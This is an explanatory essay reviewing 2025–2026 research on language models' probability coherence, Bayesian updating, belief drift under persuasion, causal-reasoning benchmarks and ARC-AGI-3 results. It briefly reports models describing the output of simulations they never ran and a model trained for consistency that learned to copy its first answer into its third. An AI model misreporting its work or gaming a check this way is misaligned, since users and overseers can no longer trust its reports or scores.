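A test that fails a model for any incoherence scores an error of 0.1 percentage points the same as an error of 50. Measuring how much the probabilities would have to change to become coherent is more informative.

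In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. Raising the first two by about 1.1 points and lowering the third by the same amount would make them consistent. When the adjustments are chosen to keep the largest change as small as possible, that change equals the profit per unit staked that a Dutch book could guarantee.

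This change averaged 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Their Brier scores were much closer, with all 15 models scoring between 0.197 and 0.216, though more coherent models did tend to forecast better. Coherence also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely. Adding irrelevant details could make its forecasts about ten times as incoherent, so giving an agent every available detail may do harm.

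Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested whether the probabilities inside 12 open models from 2024 and early 2025 were coherent. They used probes to estimate how strongly each model supported a statement, both alone and given another statement. At most 0.21% of the statement pairs in any model and subject were exactly coherent. However, the typical change needed to make them coherent was only 1.5 points per probability for city locations, 5.2 for medicine uses and 6.2 for word meanings. These numbers depend on the probe as well as the model, and a simpler probe gave larger departures from coherence.

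### One number behind sixteen answers

Probabilities could fit together perfectly and still have nothing to do with what a model decides. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore studied stated probabilities and decisions together. They gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three areas:

- Kidney screening: does this patient have chronic kidney disease?
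- Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them: is this player a werewolf?
- Social science: will people in one condition of a survey experiment score higher on average than people in the other?

Each model answered 16 questions about every case, each in a separate prompt. In three, it said how likely the event was, using a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In one, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented four decision thresholds in three ways each. For a threshold of one in three, the first version told the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 33.3%. The second told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless screening. The third offered a bet that would win 2 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 otherwise. An agent that maximises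 expected value would make the same choice in all three.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a model has one hidden number z for each case, between 0 and 1, and that all 16 answers depend on the case only through z. For a yes-or-no question j, the formula is

ln( P(yes) / P(no) ) = αⱼ + βⱼ × ln( z / (1 − z) )

βⱼ must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Each question has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which allows it to have its own threshold and amount of noise, but these stay the same for every case. When the question asks for a numerical probability, the answers scatter around z itself, which fixes the scale.

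After fitting the formula to some cases, they inferred z in new cases from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is like AUROC but also handles answers with more than two options. Guessing scores 0.5.

The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Less capable ones scored much lower because their choices followed z only weakly. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions, so one number captured nearly everything the answers had in common.

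A high score doesn't mean the belief is accurate. A model that judged kidney disease only by age would score well if it used age the same way in every answer.

The harder test was to predict kinds of answers that the formula had never seen. For this, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for all the framings and measured z from the threshold τ in the instructions:

ln( P(yes) / P(no) ) = α + β × [ ln( z / (1 − z) ) − ln( τ / (1 − τ) ) ]

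They fitted this to two framings or two subjects and predicted the third, or did both at once. For the best models, the AUROC stayed close to 1. I find this more convincing than the first result, because an accidental pattern in kidney screening probably wouldn't predict votes in a party game. The predictions for weaker models became much worse.

### Stating 60% and refusing the bet

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. At 60%, the bet gains an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the refusal seems to show that the model doesn't believe the event is 60% likely.

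But the model may have a single belief and apply the wrong threshold to it. Its threshold for a question is the value of z at which it says "yes" half the time. Suppose its threshold for this bet is 70% instead of 33.3%, with β = 4. The formula then predicts that it will accept the bet about 15% of the time when z is 60% and about 90% of the time when z is 80%. An observer who knows the threshold and β can predict the bets from the stated probabilities. If the model instead took bets on events it rated at 30% and refused those it rated at 80%, no single z for each event could explain both the rating and the bet.

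Smolin and Wilder found such shifts in the weaker models, which often needed a higher z to say "yes" when the question was about a bet. Risk aversion could explain this. The strongest models mostly used the threshold they were given, however the question presented it. A misplaced threshold still leads to worse decisions, since this model would refuse most of the good bets on events with a chance between 33.3% and 70%. To correct it, a developer would have to change how the model uses its belief rather than the belief itself.

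### What a stated probability leaves out

For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a z inferred from all the remaining answers. An earlier study of medical diagnosis by Yamin and colleagues applied a stricter standard. If a model's stated probability reflects everything the model used to judge whether a patient is ill, then also knowing the model's decision should not help predict the patient's true condition.

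Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the first group turns out to be ill more often, the decisions contain information missing from the stated probabilities. All the models in that study failed this test on all four tasks. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

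Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models' decisions moved towards a diagnosis as the probability they stated for it rose. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and task, Llama on children with fever, clearly failed this check.

The two studies' findings are more compatible than they seem. A model that rounds both 27% and 33% to 30% would fail the strict test even if its decisions matched its beliefs. Inferring z from many answers smooths out such rounding errors. When Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the strict test with z, they found little leftover information in the capable models.

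A model's stated probability also varies with chance differences in its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason through the same case five times and sampled five probabilities after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. A probability from one run is therefore an imperfect guide to the decision in another. Asking for both in the same run would be more informative, but the model might then choose its action to match the probability it had just given.

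### Moving the right distance on new evidence

An agent also has to change its beliefs by the right amount when it learns something. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

In the factory, the odds of a fault are 5 to 95 before anyone looks at the light. The light comes on for 80% of faults and on about 16.8% of mornings without a fault, so seeing the light on multiplies the odds by 4.75. The new odds are 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. An agent that moved to 10% would have updated too little, and one that moved to 60% would have updated too much.

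Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, so that models couldn't rely on memory. The prompt gave the chance of each experimental result for eight classes of protein, and the model had to update its probabilities after each of six experiments. Without reasoning, five open models gave probabilities far from those Bayes' rule implies. The newer ones often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. After the sixth experiment, all five gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal agent that chose its own experiments.

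Three of these models had a reasoning mode, which made their updates almost exact. A harder version required simulations to work out the probabilities. Without a way to run code, models sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. With Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent. So an agent that may have to update on complicated evidence should have a tool for calculating.

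Training can improve updating without any written reasoning. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) examined versions of Gemma 2 9B on a task that involved recommending one of three flights and learning a user's tastes over five rounds. The original model matched an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations about a third of the time, which is chance. The match rate was 69% for a version trained on the flights users actually chose and 84% for a version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations.

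The model learned more from the assistant's guesses than from the right answers. This makes sense because nobody could know what the user wanted in the first rounds, and a right answer doesn't show how strongly the evidence supports it. When the researchers copied the second version's internal beliefs into the first, the first version's recommendations improved, but not to the second's level, which is evidence that the beliefs influence what the model recommends.

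Coherent updating also means an agent can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. Before looking at the light, the factory agent knows its probability will change to 20% on a fifth of mornings and to 1.25% on the rest. Over all mornings, these average to its current 5%. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses this rule to study models that keep reading their own output. Such a model gains no new evidence, so its probabilities shouldn't drift steadily in one direction.

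### Beliefs in a long conversation

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a task, and asked again. In one task, models debated moral dilemmas and requests that some models accept and others refuse. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model used factual arguments to persuade it, GPT-5 changed 72.7%.

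Reading had less effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long texts on the subject, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% when it did its own research.

A model that changes its answer to agree with whoever is arguing with it fails to allow for hearing only one side, as a reasoner who knows this should. Changing one's mind after a good argument is not itself a fault, and most of these questions have no agreed answer.

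Geng and colleagues also had the models choose tools whose use implied a position. After the debates, Claude's choices changed 40.0% of the time, more often than its stated views, while GPT-5's changed 40.6% of the time, less often than its stated views. Stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, but actions kept changing after that. Asking an agent whether it still holds its original view is therefore a poor test of whether its behaviour has drifted.

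A model's beliefs can also shift without any argument. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether a run of earlier verdicts, 90% of them "yes" or 90% "no", affects a model's judgment of an unrelated item. It did, but the effect did not keep growing as the number of earlier verdicts rose from 5 to 50. A factory agent that has just passed 50 sound machines may be too ready to pass the next one, but this result suggests it would be about as biased after passing five.

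Some beliefs may be easier to change than others that look equally strong. A model might believe "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, while also finding "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if the model would keep it given most of the other statements it doesn't reject. They paired beliefs of equal strength and challenged each one three times, as a user who disagreed might. The less stable belief changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was clear in only 11. The challenges weren't designed to present good or bad evidence, so the experiment can't show whether the models would give up an unstable belief for the right reasons.

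## Do models reason from causes or repeat causal statements from text?

An agent can correctly judge how likely a fault is and still be wrong about what would prevent it. Causal knowledge is hard to test in a language model because people have already written down most of what they know about causes. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether smoking causes cancer may only be repeating a statement that appeared thousands of times in its training text.

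### The causal parrot

In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues described language models as "causal parrots". They argued that training text is full of statements about causes, which follow patterns like any other statements. A model that learns which words tend to come after "heavy rain causes" will answer questions about floods correctly, because it has learned a pattern in the writing of people who understood how rain causes floods.

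Such a model could also learn mistakes from what people leave out. Writers mark causes with phrases such as "leads to", but they seldom mention that two events were unrelated. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) suggests that this may be why several GPT models tended to report causes where there were none.

One reply is that recalled knowledge is still useful to an agent. Most people who avoid touching live wires learned of the danger from others. Recall fails when the agent has to combine causes in a way that nobody has written down, as with the warning light that shares a circuit with the cooling fan.

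### Keeping the answer out of the training text

Researchers have several ways to stop a model from passing causal tests by recall. The simplest is to invent the variables. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), one version of CLadder, a widely used set of causal questions, includes the premise "zory affects gwet". Another version uses real words but false premises, such as that ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs, so a model that relies on what it has read will often be wrong. Researchers can also pair similar questions that have opposite answers, so that a model can't get both right by matching words.

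Most of these tests also state a causal graph (a list of which variables affect which) and the relevant probabilities, so that the right answer follows by calculation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that because the question supplies everything the model needs, the test measures only how accurately the model carries out the reasoning. An agent in a real factory would first have to work out the graph.

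### A question on which the records mislead

Suppose a factory treats some of its machines with a special oil. Old machines are more likely to get the oil and also more likely to break down.

| Age of machine | Share of all machines | Share that get the oil | Break down with the oil | Break down without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| New | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The oil looks harmful if we simply compare the machines that got it with those that didn't. Of the treated machines, 80% are old, so their breakdown rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. Only 20% of the untreated machines are old, so their rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

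To find out what the oil does, we need to know what would happen if somebody gave it to every machine. Half of those machines would be old, so we use the factory's overall mix of ages:

P(breakdown | do(oil)) = Σ P(age) × P(breakdown | oil, age)

The breakdown rate would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% if every machine got the oil, and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% if none did. The oil prevents breakdowns, and it looked harmful only because the factory gives it mostly to machines that were already likely to fail.

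The answer reverses if every number stays the same but "old" and "new" become "shaking" and "steady", and the oil makes machines more likely to shake. The first calculation is then the right one. Shaking machines break down more often, so by causing more shaking, the oil raises the breakdown rate from 16% to 25%. Because the numbers are the same in both stories, only the causal graph shows which calculation to use.

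### How current models score on CLadder

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023. It has 10,112 yes-or-no questions covering association, intervention and counterfactuals, the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program produces the questions by combining a causal graph of yes-or-no variables with a query, computing the answer, and turning the graph and query into English with a template. The first models tested scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

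Corr2Cause, another 2023 test by Jin and colleagues, instead states which variables are correlated and asks whether a particular causal relationship follows. The 17 models they tested did little better than chance. Further training on such questions helped, but the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

Current models do far better on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. The table shows some of their results. The last column covers counterfactual questions with fixed rules and no probabilities.

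| Model | All questions | Fixed-rule counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 52.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 61.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Random forest (not a language model) | 86.8% | 48.6% |

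The small open models score close to chance, while the frontier models get most questions right, especially when they reason in writing first. Recalled facts can't explain the best scores, because GPT-5.5 with reasoning did about as well on CLadder questions with invented or unrelated variables (94.1% correct) and implausible causes (95.2%) as on everyday ones.

### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues have a different explanation for the high scores. The program that generates CLadder's questions leaves patterns in them, and a model that has seen enough of the questions could learn these patterns instead of the reasoning. For example, many questions about the effect of an action give the chance of the outcome without the action and then with it, so a model can answer them by comparing the first two numbers.

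To test how well such patterns predict the answers, they trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. They gave it only surface features, such as the length of the question, its first two numbers, and whether it contained certain phrases, and it still got 87% of the answers right. CLadder has been public since 2023, so its questions are very likely in the training data of newer models.

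The researchers also deleted parts of the questions. Deleting the causal graph and the background information lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted the probabilities instead, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They conclude that the models are most likely using superficial patterns.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who saw the oil table without a graph would pick the right calculation, because everyone knows that oil doesn't make a machine old. Common knowledge helps in the same way with CLadder's everyday variables. It can also produce better answers than guessing when the numbers are missing, and for some graphs the answer follows from the graph alone.

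The results in the last column of the table fit their explanation less well. The random forest did no better than chance on fixed-rule counterfactuals, so the surface features it used don't predict those answers. GPT-5.5 got 94% of these questions right with reasoning, 24 percentage points more than without it. A learned shortcut should work about as well without written reasoning, so the gain suggests that the model was calculating the answers.

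Their evidence of fragility is more convincing. They ran some questions 100 times on GPT-5.2, deleting one token at a time. GPT-5.2 got one question right every time, but almost always got it wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It got a nearly identical question right only 8% of the time. The model was apparently answering without reasoning, and in that setting it gets 75% of questions of this type right, compared with 99% when it reasons.

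### A test on which GPT-5.5 scores 50%

If the models had learned to reason about causes, their skill should carry over to similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names. GPT-5.5 got 51.9% right without reasoning and 50.3% with it, and no other commercial model scored above 52.2%.

However, these models had to answer in one word, and scores on this test depend heavily on the prompt. In *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 75.8% when told to write out the causal graph and classify the question first. It scored 89.4% with a prompt that contained worked examples and led it through each step, including a final check.

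The expected answers also seem to depend on an unstated rule that only the stated causes can produce the events. A typical question states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, then asks whether Y would occur without X. But X causing V1 doesn't rule out other causes of V1. A flood can ruin a cellar, for example, but so can a burst pipe. Two PhD students averaged 97.75% on a sample of the questions after practising on examples and receiving guidelines. The worked examples in the best prompt may have taught GPT-4o the same rule.

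The random forest got 79.1% of CounterBench's answers right, so CounterBench also has surface patterns. The frontier models scored at chance on it, so they were evidently not using those patterns. This makes it less likely that such patterns explain their scores on CLadder.

### Paired questions and reversed changes

Two other tests from 2026 used only small open models, so they don't show what frontier models can do.

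*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs of questions about the same three events. One asks whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon season (no). The other asks whether the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One question from each pair went into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that repeats the answer it learned for similar wording will be wrong.

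They trained Llama 3.2 3B in several ways. Training it on answers alone barely helped, while adding the reasoning steps helped a lot, especially when one variable caused the other two or when two variables caused the third:

| How the three events are related | No training | Answers only | Answers with reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event causes the other two | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Each event causes the next | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
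| Two events cause the third | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% |

*CausalFlip* penalises word matching but doesn't rule out recall, so the gain may not reflect better causal reasoning. The steps for the umbrella question state that umbrella sales do not cause traffic jams and that the season accounts for the link between them, which almost gives away the answer to the test question about the same events. The questions also contain no graph, so the model still needs to know what a monsoon does.

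*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. The model answers a question, makes a change to it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, a machine that makes 40 parts an hour makes 240 parts in 6 hours. If it had run for 8 hours, it would have made 320. When the model changes the time back to 6 hours, its answer should return to 240. A model that answers 230 both the first and third time passes the test despite being wrong, so the test measures consistency rather than accuracy.

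The researchers tested six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school mathematics, most of the models were right more often than they were consistent, which the researchers attributed to memorised answers. On short computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate. On competition mathematics, the models did poorly on both measures. The researchers also used consistency as a filter, making a model try again until its first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved the models' answers to most school problems with an added condition, but on altered programs it helped only the Llama models.

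Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because the model writes all three answers in one text and can copy the first answer into the third without reversing anything. When the researchers rewarded Llama 3.2 3B for consistency and deliberately trained it for too long, it began to make the answers match in this way. They suggest stopping the training early or asking the three questions separately, which takes more compute.

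### Open-ended what-if questions

Frontier models do very well on short counterfactual questions that change one premise. Zhao and colleagues caution that models may not do as well on long texts in which several events interact. They cite another test in which models did much worse when they had to judge how strongly different events contributed to an outcome.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested six frontier models on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers scored the explanations. GPT-5.4 broke each answer into claims and the causal links between them, then checked whether the answer clearly stated each link. It also graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the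 main mechanisms. The final score is the average of these two scores.

| Model | Links clearly stated | Requirements met | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

The researchers then sorted the faults in answers that scored below 60. The most common was a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its supposed effect, which appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. Another fault was drifting from the premise back towards the real world, which happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'.

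These scores are not enough to show the breakdown in counterfactual reasoning that the paper's title suggests. No human experts answered the same questions, and an expert writing a few pages about a world without smartphones would surely skip some steps too. The score for causal links also depends on how clearly a model spells out its reasoning, because the grader checks whether the answer states a link, not whether the link is true. Still, the drift towards the real world is what we would expect if recalled facts interfere with reasoning. GPT-5.5 was much less prone to this drift than the other models.

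### Does accurate prediction require the mechanism?

All these tests question a model in words. Another approach is to train a network to predict something that follows a known law, then check whether it has learned the law. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained those shapes and also applied to problems that Kepler's rules did not cover.

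In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. The model learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen.

To find out what the network had learned, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some conclusions when the data allow several. Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The network reads lists of moves, and different lists can lead to the same place: starting from the left end, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at the second position. The probe works as follows:

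1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on 100 lists of moves with the right labels.
3. Ask it to label new lists.
4. Repeat this many times with new random labels.

A network that tracks the walker's position should give the same label to any two lists that end at the same place, and often different labels to lists that end at different places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second. Before the probe, its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

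For the orbits, the state equivalent to the walker's position is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer did badly here too, often treating orbits in very similar states differently and orbits in very different states alike.

### The nonsensical law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then trained the orbit network further to predict the force on each planet. They showed it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is

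F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and for another F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Each of the five samples produced a different formula. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses and positions instead, the same program recovered Newton's law.

A planet's mass hardly affects its path, so nobody could work out the size of the force from the path alone. The researchers accounted for this in both tests. In the first, they rescaled the forces so that mass dropped out, and in the second, they gave the network the true force at two points on each test orbit. They also repeated the probe with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got nearly the same results.

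The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning the law in a form that it can apply to a new task. This fits the theorems on world models, which require success at a range of goals, whereas this network had only one. The strange formulas should not be taken as laws that the network had adopted, because a program that has to fit a formula to erratic predictions will return something odd.

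*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces much of the failure to the network's design. The orbit transformer treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring places. The paper reports that transformers can learn the Newtonian model after a few general changes, which build in the assumptions that space and time are continuous and that the next position depends mainly on the most recent ones. The number of past positions a network could use also affected which model it learned. So a network that predicts accurately may have learned the mechanism, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee it.

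### The board inside an Othello network

Experiments with the board game Othello seemed to show that a model can do more than repeat its training data. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board. They could then read the state of the board from the numbers inside the network. When they changed those numbers to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

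Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result when they applied their probe to Othello. A transformer trained on the game was no more likely than an untrained one to treat two move lists alike when they led to the same board (0.70 versus 0.71). It was also worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 versus 0.84).

The researchers think the network groups boards by which moves are legal next. When they trained another type of network to draw the board, it often put some pieces in the wrong place, but the wrong board had the same legal moves as the right one. This makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move, since two boards with the same legal moves are nearly interchangeable for that task.

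The two findings are compatible. A network can contain information about the board and use it to choose moves, but still fail to build on that information when learning something new. Building on it matters more for an agent, because a new goal may depend on a part of the board that never affected the old one.

### From small networks to language models

The orbit network had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained only on coordinates. A large language model's training text includes Newton's law, many explanations of it, and thousands of solved problems. But a model that can write down the law may still not use it to predict numbers. When Vafa and colleagues gave large language models a similar task, the formulas fitted to the models' force predictions did not match Newton's law either.

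As with the small networks, a language model's skill at predicting text, or at any single task, therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced the skill. Researchers can check in the same way, by giving the model a new task that depends on the same mechanism, with too few examples to learn the task from scratch. But the small networks' scores are weak evidence of how a frontier model would do. In both kinds of experiment, testing what a model can do with its knowledge is safer than testing whether the knowledge is present somewhere in the model.

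### Training on simulated causes

If models lack practice at causal reasoning, developers could provide it. But nobody can observe what would have happened if a patient had taken a different drug, so real counterfactual questions have no known answers to check against. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses simulators instead. A language model writes a causal system as a short program, adding one variable at a time, and running the program gives the correct answer to any question about the system.

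To answer a counterfactual question, the model being trained has to infer the hidden conditions from the program and what happened, apply the change, and work out every resulting value. The researchers used Qwen2.5 3B and gave the variables meaningless four-letter names. They trained the model only on solutions that reached a right answer, starting with systems of two variables and moving up to eight. Increasing the size gradually worked better than training on the same number of questions from only the smallest or only the largest systems.

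They then tested the model on new systems with up to ten variables, some with meaningless names and some about medicine, which had not appeared in training.

| Model | Meaningless variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no such training | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, no such training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
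| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. An answer counts only if every value is right, so a model that got each of ten values right 92% of the time would pass about 43% of the time if its errors were independent. An agent that could run code would also have little need to work through the program by hand.

The gains transfer, but not fully. The trained model improved by 24 percentage points on meaningless variables and by 13 on medical ones. It also improved on medical systems described in ordinary English and on problems other researchers wrote. But Qwen3 4B, a newer model of about the same size, did better on the medical systems without this training.

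We don't yet know whether the training transfers to much larger systems, since ten variables is only slightly more than eight. The CLadder experiments are a reason for caution. When Clarke and colleagues trained four small open models on 16,000 CLadder questions, all four scored above 94% on new questions from the same program. Versions trained on 4,000 questions scored only 59% to 72% on CounterBench, below the random forest's 79%. *CauSim*'s systems vary more than CLadder's templates, so shortcuts should be harder to find. But every question still states the rules in full, so the training gives a model no practice at discovering them.

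## Can agents discover how an unfamiliar system works by acting in it?

An agent that takes over an unfamiliar factory gets no list of rules, so it has to find them by changing something and watching what happens.

Acting in an unfamiliar system is the most direct test of an agent's causal model. Nobody has written the rules down, so the agent can't recall them. It also sets the variables itself, so it sees the effects of interventions instead of correlations like the one that made the machine oil look harmful. But it has to choose what to try. Unplugging the warning light could show whether the light causes faults, but running the machine for another week with it plugged in would not, because the records would look the same either way.

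Results from 2026 range from nearly perfect to poor, sometimes for the same model. GPT-6 Astra solves almost everything in ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind, but fewer than half of the cases in another test, ACED.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

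Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered so far. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents' goals.

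To make guessing useless, the designers also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the tutorials. They also checked that games were different enough from each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games probably shared too many rules.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, and 55 more for its competition. The private games are harder, and most of their rules don't appear in the public ones.

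### Counting actions

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each game. A typical person might not finish them all.

For each level, the foundation ranked the people who completed it by the number of actions they took. The middle person's count is the human baseline, h. If an agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

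level score = (h / a)², up to a limit of 115%

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but the test stops an agent at five times the baseline to save money.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the last. Its score is

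(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 31.7%

So an agent that scores about 30% may have finished most of the levels. Because agents can earn partial credit, a score below 1% is much worse than it sounds. An agent would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first of five levels in every game and took 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline.

The action count covers both exploration (finding out what the keys do) and execution (using that knowledge to win). It doesn't include anything that happens inside the model, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower an agent's score.

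### From below 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two newer models did no better in May. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new record of 30.2% for Opus 5 at its "high" reasoning setting.

Scores jumped again in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results, gives new scores for frontier models with both harnesses. The table combines these scores with earlier results on the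 semi-private games.

| Model | First tested | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
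| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

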